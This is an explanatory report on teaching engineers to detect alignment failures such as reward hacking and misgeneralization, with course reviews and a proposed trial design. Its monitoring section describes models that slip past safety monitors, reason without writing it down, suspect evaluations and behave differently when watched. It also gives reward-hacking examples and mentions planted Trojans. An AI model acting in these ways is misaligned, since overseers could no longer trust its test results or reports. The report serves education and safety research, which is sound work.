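A checklist can remind engineers what to check, so they don't have to rely on memory. It can also give them some authority when they raise a concern, because it is easier to point to an unfinished item than to a vague worry.

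In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They worried that people would misuse checklists that were not based on practitioners' needs, for example by ticking boxes without thinking. The practitioners' contributions suggested that a good checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of individuals already pushing for fairness.

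The best checklist items specify what to check. The *AI Fairness Checklist* warns that considering each demographic group separately can hide harms to people who belong to several groups. A face-recognition model might work well for women on average and for Black people on average, but badly for Black women. An engineer who reads that item knows to calculate accuracy for combinations of groups. Likewise, an item on misgeneralization should require engineers to list whatever coincided with the goal in the training data.

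General-purpose resources such as checklists often lack the detail relevant to a particular team, though. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examines how practitioners might adapt the fairness checklist to their own work. Whoever adapts it needs to understand how the product could fail, so teaching is still needed.

These studies show what practitioners want from a checklist and what they would have to do to use one, but they did not measure whether a checklist changes what a company releases. The closest evidence comes from the password experiments. Asking participants for security made more difference there than any course discussed so far has been shown to make, though only for a familiar problem. The cue in Boyd's datasheets was less effective.

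Required reviews can also become less effective over time, as Boyd warned about standing ethics questions. A team could reduce the problem by changing some of the questions after each failure it finds.

### How AI systems check each other

Because AI agents produce far more transcripts than people can read, companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads a record of the agent's actions, such as the commands it ran and their results, and often the reasoning the agent wrote while planning. If something looks wrong, the monitor can trigger an automatic safeguard or flag it for a person to review. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies among the things monitoring can detect, and cautions that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

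AI checkers are already better than people at some of this work. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, the best model fully identified flaws almost twice as often as the human auditors. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be averaged into a general detection rate, but they show that a company relying only on human reviewers is now missing faults that a machine would find.

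A monitor's test results can also lead people to trust it far too much. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one monitor, since retired, missed at most 0.5% of harmful actions in a standard test but 23% in a harder one.

False alarms are a problem for monitors as well as for human auditors. Suppose a monitor checks a million sessions, catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces about 10,000 alarms, and only about one in a hundred is real. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person about 210 working days. The company can use another model to sort the alarms, or make the monitor less sensitive, but somebody has to decide how many real failures the company is willing to miss in exchange for fewer alarms to check.

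### Monitoring is getting harder

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems was likely to change. It predicted that this ability would erode unless somebody intervened. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than expected.

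One of those properties is that models write down their reasoning on difficult problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported that AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. Monitoring written reasoning reveals less about a model that can do more of the work without writing it down.

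Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't prove that it behaved better as a result, but AISI also found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

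A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 500 cases of a test. If the cases are typical of real use, the true failure rate is very probably below 0.6%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only the other 20 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and 20 clean cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. An automated report would show the same perfect score either way. An engineer who understands misgeneralization has a reason to ask which figure applies.

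### The work that is left for people

People still direct most of the work at the leading companies. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated but that humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

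That 88% doesn't measure oversight, because an engineer who tells an agent to make a page load faster has steered the change but may never read the code. In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) identifies reviewing as the next bottleneck, which is consistent with people being able to request far more code than they can check.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work. The company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. People's decisions are therefore mostly about what a result means and how to respond to it.

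The division is changing quickly, and outsiders can't easily follow it. Google DeepMind's October report found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, but by late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies directly track how automation affects oversight, because benchmarks of what models can do don't show whether people are keeping up.

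### Does teaching matter less or more?

An engineer's ability to notice faults is less valuable when automated checks would catch many of them anyway. In the invented example, a monitor might catch 80% of the 100 faults, regardless of which ones the engineers notice. Engineers who notice 40% would miss 60 faults, and the monitor would catch 48 of those, bringing the total caught to 88. Teaching engineers to notice 60% would raise that total to only 92. If the company still remedied a quarter of the faults caught, the course would lead to one more repair.

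But a monitor's misses are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Suppose half of the faults are of kinds that nobody set it up to look for, and it catches none of those. Together, the engineers and the monitor would then notice 64 faults. Teaching all the engineers to notice 60% would raise that to 76. A single engineer who thought of new checks covering half of the missing kinds would also raise it to 76, even if nobody else got better at noticing faults.

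The second calculation seems closer to the real cases. Anthropic's automated reviews covered only a sample of test transcripts before the false police tip, and OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy. At both companies, machines could have done far more of the searching if somebody had chosen the right place to search. AI models can also suggest checks and will probably get better at it, so people's advantage in choosing where to look may not last. For now, a company might gain more from thoroughly training a few people to design and question its checks than from making everyone slightly more vigilant.

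Universities have a harder decision because they have to plan further ahead. OpenAI hopes to have a human-supervised automated AI researcher by March 2028. A student who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate about two years later. By then, machines may be checking code line by line for hardcoded answers. Someone will probably still have to ask whether the test resembles the conditions the model will face after release, and have enough authority to delay the release if it doesn't.

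## How is alignment taught now, and how could a course be tested?

Universities now teach reward hacking and misgeneralization in separate safety courses and in ordinary machine-learning courses. The published evaluations of these courses mostly report what students thought of the teaching, and none measured how many hidden failures students could find. A trial could measure this, but it would need several hundred students to show that teaching helps at all, and thousands to show which format works better.

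### Separate safety courses

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week graduate course at a science and engineering university in Japan that met once a week for three and a half hours. The 35 students studied the basics of machine learning, then generative models, then alignment, and did no programming. Halfway through, each group picked a known kind of failure, such as a badly specified reward, and presented ways to test for it and reduce it. For the final project, each group planned how to assess the risks of a topic of its choice.

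The university surveyed the students at the end of the course, and 19 answered. Sixteen felt they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety, while two felt they had not achieved it at all. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to answer. They did not test students before and after the course or have anyone grade the final reports blind, though they plan to add such checks. Several students reasonably asked for coding or live demonstrations, since planning a test only on paper doesn't show them when their first guess is wrong.

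Tan and colleagues also compared nine other courses and programmes. Three of them, at Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, required substantial technical practice, such as attacking a model with difficult inputs. The Japanese ones concentrated on ethics and general literacy. The nine were chosen as illustrations, so the proportions are weak evidence about courses in general.

MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading course run by a student group. It covers reward misspecification, misgeneralization and oversight. Participants meet in small groups and have no work between meetings. According to MIT's *Week 2*, they should be able to explain how a proxy differs from the intended goal, describe the main ways that proxies fail, and evaluate methods such as learning from human feedback. Someone could do all of that without having found a failure. The group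 has not published an evaluation with the curriculum.

In 2022, the Center for AI Safety released *Introduction to ML Safety*, a course with lectures, readings, and written and programming assignments. In one assignment, students had to detect Trojans, which are flaws that someone puts into a model by tampering with its training data so that it misbehaves only on particular inputs. The assignment resembles a test with seeded faults, except that students knew what they were looking for.

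That summer, the center taught the material in a ten-week online programme. Woodside reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. Of the graduates, 44 said that the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite. Most students did well on a final exam, which is better evidence of learning than a survey. But 90% of the graduates had already had some contact with AI safety or the effective altruism movement, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen in an ordinary machine-learning class.

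Harvard's first AI safety course, taught by Boaz Barak in autumn 2025, was more practical. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the course's head teaching assistant, students had to reproduce a published safety result to get in. They then reproduced another with a small change, such as a different model or dataset, and finished with a research project. Checking whether a result holds under different conditions is very similar to moving the coin in CoinRun. The course's evaluation consisted of two questionnaires, with 35 and 21 responses. Students liked the course but wanted projects to start earlier and grading criteria to be clearer.

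Other universities have since started their own courses. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* had a lecture on reward hacking in February 2026, and the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) combines lectures with exercises. In UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), homework counted for 40% of the grade, and a project and a final quiz counted for 25% each. These grades can show what students know about safety, but not whether they would look for a problem in someone else's project.

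### Safety inside machine-learning courses

The best example of embedded teaching about alignment is a homework problem in Stanford's reinforcement-learning course. *CS 234 Winter 2026 Assignment 1* (2026) begins with a shop whose agent earns 1 point for each sale and 100 for filling the shelves. The agent starts with three items, and the shelves hold ten. With four steps, it earns the most by selling everything, but with seven it earns the most by buying until the shelves are full. The same reward can produce opposite behaviour, depending on how many steps the agent has.

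In the next problem, headed "Reward Hacking", designers want to shorten everyone's commute, so they reward a self-driving car for raising the average speed of all the cars on the road. The car's best strategy is to park and never join the motorway, because merging would slow the drivers behind it, and one stationary car can lower the average less than a queue of slow ones. Students have to explain the car's behaviour and suggest a better reward.

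The problem is worth 5 of the assignment's 68 points. It takes little time and follows naturally from the mathematics, as supporters of embedding want. But the assignment states that the car's behaviour is wrong, so students only practise explaining and repairing a failure that someone else noticed.

In the course's ethics lectures, students compare possible targets for alignment, such as what users intend, what they prefer and what is in their best interests (Stanford Embedded Ethics, *Reinforcement Learning*). *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026) adds the interests of people other than the user. Comparing these targets could help an engineer decide what a model should do, but it would not help them notice that the car has parked.

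The general AI course at the University of Illinois has a whole lecture on the subject, Hasegawa-Johnson's *Reward Hacking*. One example is an agent that was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face, so it turned the brick upside down. The lecture includes a quiz and recommends checking outcomes frequently in case the stated goal no longer describes what people want.

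Harvard's embedded ethics programme has also moved closer to alignment since its pilot. It chose reward functions as the topic for a 2022–23 reinforcement-learning course because they are distinctive to that kind of machine learning (Harvard Embedded EthiCS, 2023). MIT has published a lab assignment on social and ethical responsibility for the reinforcement-learning part of its introductory machine-learning course.

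At the University of Washington Bothell, 46 students began an introductory AI course in spring 2026 by playing Universal Paperclips, a browser game about an AI that makes as many paperclips as it can. They then wrote about how the game illustrated badly specified goals and the limits of human oversight. Pisan (2026) describes the course in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* but explicitly makes no claims about what the students learned.

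Pisan had also planned for students to build a language model from scratch, but dropped this when time ran short. In the 2022 summer programme, students spent about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three because the deep-learning material was so hard. Safety exercises in a technical course could easily be cut or shortened too, unless they count towards the grade.

*Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) examined six AI courses and found a related gap. All six covered harms to society, but not all connected those harms to particular technical choices, and they rarely explicitly assessed professional skills such as critical evaluation. The connections were strongest in courses built around cases or projects. The researchers selected courses that dealt with AI's effects on society, so ordinary machine-learning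 courses probably do worse.

### How often do knowledgeable people get a reward wrong?

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues came closer to counting failures, although they were not testing a course. They recruited 30 people from four US research universities who had used or studied reinforcement learning in depth, and gave each an hour to design a reward for a simple game called Hungry Thirsty.

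In the game, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to spend as few of its 200 steps as possible hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could train several agents before submitting their best attempt, and the top ten earned a bonus.

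The 30 people were fairly knowledgeable, and the reward was made of just four numbers. Twenty-five submitted a reward that worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. Only 14 submitted one that also worked when the two were in opposite corners, so more than half left a serious flaw in the reward.

The main cause was a misunderstanding of how rewards accumulate. Most participants ranked the four states from worst to best and gave each a number to match, but an agent maximizes the total reward over time. If being hungry but not thirsty earns even a modest reward, the agent may do best by standing next to the water and collecting that reward at every step. Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards adding up. This is a promising topic to teach because a lecturer could explain it in ten minutes, but the study covered only one game and did not test any teaching.

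### A programme that combines both formats

Research on other subjects suggests starting with a short separate course on alignment, then spreading exercises across ordinary technical courses. Nobody has tested this programme.

The separate course could take four hours. Engineers rarely test for a flaw they haven't thought of, so everyone needs to learn early what reward hacking, misgeneralization and oversight gaps are. One specialist can teach this to the whole year group. There is little reason to make it much longer, since the pooled evaluations have mixed results on whether extra hours help.

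Students would then do one two-hour exercise in each of the next four semesters. The Toronto studies support spacing modules out, but they measured confidence, so we can only guess that the same is true of skill. Each exercise should cover a new kind of failure, and one person should keep a list of those covered so that lecturers don't repeat them.

| Ordinary topic | Failure to cover | Exercise |
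|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Misgeneralization | List everything that coincides with the right answer in the training images, then collect images that separate two of those things |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward hacking | Decide whether an agent with a high score is ready to use |
| Models that write code | Hardcoded answers | Review code that passes all its tests, then write new tests |
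| Running AI agents | Oversight gaps | Perform a harmless action and check whether the log records it |

The exercises should not have "safety" in the title, because the password experiments showed how much a request changes what people do. Some ordinary assignments should also have high scores that accurately reflect how well the model works. Otherwise, students will learn to expect a trick every time, when not every real project contains one.

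Some courses use regular reviews instead. *From Understanding to Creation* (2026) describes an introductory AI course for students of any subject, in which every checkpoint in the final project includes a review of ethics, privacy and security. These reviews are a sensible way to catch familiar problems, but students always know when to look for them.

### One exercise in detail

Hungry Thirsty would work well for the reinforcement-learning exercise because the grid is tiny and the flaw is easy to see once someone looks. The lecturer gives students the following reward, which a participant in Booth and colleagues' study designed.

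| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 |

Students first train the agent with the food and water in neighbouring corners, where it learns to eat and drink as intended. They then train it again with the food in the opposite corner. Its score rises from about −10, which an agent would get by staying hungry and thirsty throughout, to nearly 100. The only question in the handout is whether the agent is ready to use.

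Students who watch a few games will see the agent walk to the water and stay there. It almost never eats, though eating was its only task. Students who looked only at the score will probably have approved it. The lecturer can count how many approved it before telling anyone to watch the games.

**Students state a hypothesis and test it.** One explanation is that the agent needs more training to find the food. Another is that it gets too much reward for standing by the water. Students write down which explanation they believe and what they would expect to see if it were right. If the agent needs more training, running it for ten times as long should make it eat. If the reward is the problem, changing the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.5 to 0 should make it eat without extra training. Students need this step because, as Johnson and colleagues found, a convincing first guess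 is often wrong.

A rough calculation shows why the second explanation is right. Standing by the water earns about 0.5 points per step, while eating earns 1. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so it can eat for about ten steps, which earns 5 points more than standing still. It then has to walk back thirsty, which earns 0.55 points less per step than standing still. If the walk is three steps, the agent loses only 1.65 points and the trip is well worth it. If the walk is nine steps, it loses 4.95 points, almost the whole gain. It also has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty (0.9<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.39), and has to turn back if it doesn't, so on average it does better by staying by the water.

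The simplest way to repair the reward is to score what the designers wanted, giving the agent 1 point for every step on which it isn't hungry and nothing otherwise. Booth and colleagues report that all the learning methods they offered could learn from this reward, yet 97% of participants added something to it. Students should then test the repaired agent in all 12 arrangements of food and water and count the steps on which it wasn't hungry. Judging the agent by its own reward could repeat the original mistake.

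Finally, each group writes a short message to an imaginary manager who has already announced the agent's high score. The message should explain what is wrong, give the evidence and recommend whether to delay the launch. This gives students a little practice at the uncomfortable task of giving a manager unwelcome news, which Katsarov and colleagues' results suggest is worth including.

An AI assistant could probably do the whole exercise, so students should do it in class and get most of their marks for the hypothesis and the test. Pisan used in-class work and personal reflections for the same reason.

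The lecturer should also do the exercise before setting it. Pisan's students endorsed a rule that their teacher must solve any assignment generated by an AI system. The rule was sensible, because Pisan checked three citations that Gemini had put into the class materials and found none valid.

Training a model on a flawed reward may also not produce the intended failure. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that when researchers tried to make coding models learn to cheat during training, the models learned very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for ways to cheat. A lecturer who wants to use a language model could adapt walkinglabs' *Extended Practice*, in which students train a small model on a deliberately flawed reward. The students record the reward and the length and repetitiveness of the model's answers, and read some of the answers.

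### How to test the programme

A trial would need four groups with the same number of teaching hours, so that no format could produce better results just because it had more time.

| Group | Separate safety course | Safety exercises in technical courses | Extra machine-learning teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual teaching | None | None | 12 hours |
| Standalone | 12 hours | None | None |
| Embedded | None | 12 hours | None |
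| Both | 4 hours | 8 hours | None |

The three safety groups should get content that is as similar as possible. This is feasible, since *The AI Policy Module* (2025) describes material that its developers first taught in an introductory machine-learning course and then adapted for a separate ethics course. The researchers would randomly assign whole classes to groups, because a lecturer can't easily embed an exercise for only half the class.

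All the groups should finish in the same month. Six months later, each student would review two machine-learning projects, in random order, and say whether each is ready to release. One project would contain a seeded fault and the other would be clean. The instructions would not mention safety or suggest that anything might be wrong. A separate sample of students could take a test right after the teaching. The main group should not take it, because it would show them what the researchers were interested in.

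Some of the seeded faults should be kinds the teaching covered, and some should be new. If students find only the familiar ones, they have just learned a list of faults. A student would have to name a fault and point to the evidence to get credit for finding it, since "this might be reward hacking" could apply to almost any project. The graders should not know which group a student was in.

Everyone in the trial should have the same AI assistant, because engineers now work with one. The researchers would first have to check that the assistant doesn't find the faults by itself, or the trial would mostly measure the assistant's skill.

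Students would have to agree to take part without knowing exactly what the study was about, and get a full explanation afterwards. The researchers would need an ethics board's approval for this. They would also have to work hard to keep students from dropping out, since the 2022 summer programme lost about 40% of its students in ten weeks even though it paid them.

### How many students would it take?

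Suppose 40% of students find the fault after the usual teaching and 55% find it after safety teaching. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of people in each group who find the fault. The 7.85 comes from choosing two conventional values, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) and a 5% chance of a false positive, in either direction, when there is no difference. If the shares are 40% and 55%, the study needs about 170 people per group.

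Comparing the formats is much harder. If 55% of students find the fault after a separate course and 60% after embedded teaching, the trial needs about 1,530 people per group to detect the difference. That is nine times as many people, because the difference is a third as large. The gap in Watts and colleagues' meta-analysis was even smaller, at 0.07 standard deviations, and would take about 3,200 people per group to detect.

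These figures apply only if students' results are independent, but students in the same class share a lecturer and talk to one another, so their results tend to be similar. Researchers allow for this clustering by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of students per class and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between classes. With 30 students per class and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 2.45.

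| Comparison | People per group | After allowing for clustering | Classes per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% against 55% | 170 | About 420 | 14 |
| 55% against 60% | 1,530 | About 3,750 | 125 |

If 30% of students left before the follow-up, even the smaller trial would need to enroll about 600 people per group, or 2,400 in all. Several universities could manage that together, but the larger trial would probably not be feasible.

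If each student reviewed four flawed projects instead of one, and a student's results on any two of them had a correlation of 0.2, the study would need 60% fewer students, before allowing for clustering. The reviews could be short, because Shenoy and colleagues' auditors found most of the flaws they identified in the first half hour. But students who found one flaw would start looking for others, so the researchers would have to spread the reviews over several weeks and include plenty of projects without flaws.

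A realistic trial could therefore show whether safety teaching helps, but probably not whether embedding it works slightly better than a separate course. If the formats differ by only five percentage points, though, a department can reasonably choose whichever is cheaper or easier to keep going.

### Finding more faults or just flagging more projects

The trial needs clean projects because a course could make students more suspicious of everything. They would then flag more flawed projects without being any better at telling them from clean ones.

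Researchers separate the two effects with a measure called d-prime (*d′*), which uses the share of flawed projects that people flag (hits) and the share of clean projects that they flag (false alarms):

*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. The idea is that reviewers feel some degree of suspicion about every project and flag those above a threshold. *d′* measures how much more suspicious they are of flawed projects than of clean ones, wherever they set the threshold.

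| Invented result | Hits | False alarms | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual teaching | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |
| After a course that makes students flag more | 60% | 21% | 1.06 |
| After a course that improves their judgment | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |

After either course, students flag 60% of flawed projects, up from 40%, so the two courses would look equally good in a trial that used only flawed projects. But students from the first course are hardly any better than before at telling flawed projects from clean ones.

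*d′* compares how one group of people responds to two kinds of project, while the similarly named effect size *d* compares two groups. A course could produce a large *d* for the number of projects students flag and leave *d′* unchanged.

Flagging more projects can still be useful. Suppose a company has 1,000 projects and 50 are flawed. Reviewers with the usual teaching would flag 20 of the flawed projects and 95 of the clean ones. Reviewers from the first course would flag 30 flawed projects and about 200 clean ones. If a missed fault could do serious damage and a false alarm takes an hour to check, catching ten more faults may justify about 105 more false alarms. But the company could probably get much the same result without the 12 hours of teaching, by sending reviewers an email telling them to flag anything they have doubts about.

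Measuring *d′* takes more data than counting hits. With 170 people per group, each reviewing one flawed and one clean project, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 0.4 or 0.5, even without clustering. An improvement in *d′* from 1.03 to 1.53 could easily fail to reach statistical significance. This is another reason to give each student several projects.

### A smaller first step

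A single lecturer could learn something useful from a small trial. In Stanford's homework, for example, a random half of the students could get the self-driving car problem as it is now. The other half could get the same car and reward without the heading, along with a graph of the rising average speed and a recording of the traffic, and have to say whether the car is ready for the road.

This would show how much students depend on being told that a failure exists, though it would not test a course. Suppose 80% of students with the original version can explain why the car parks, but only 20% of the others mention that it never joins the motorway. A gap that large would be clear even in a class of 40, and the lecturer would know that the students understand reward hacking but don't yet look for it.
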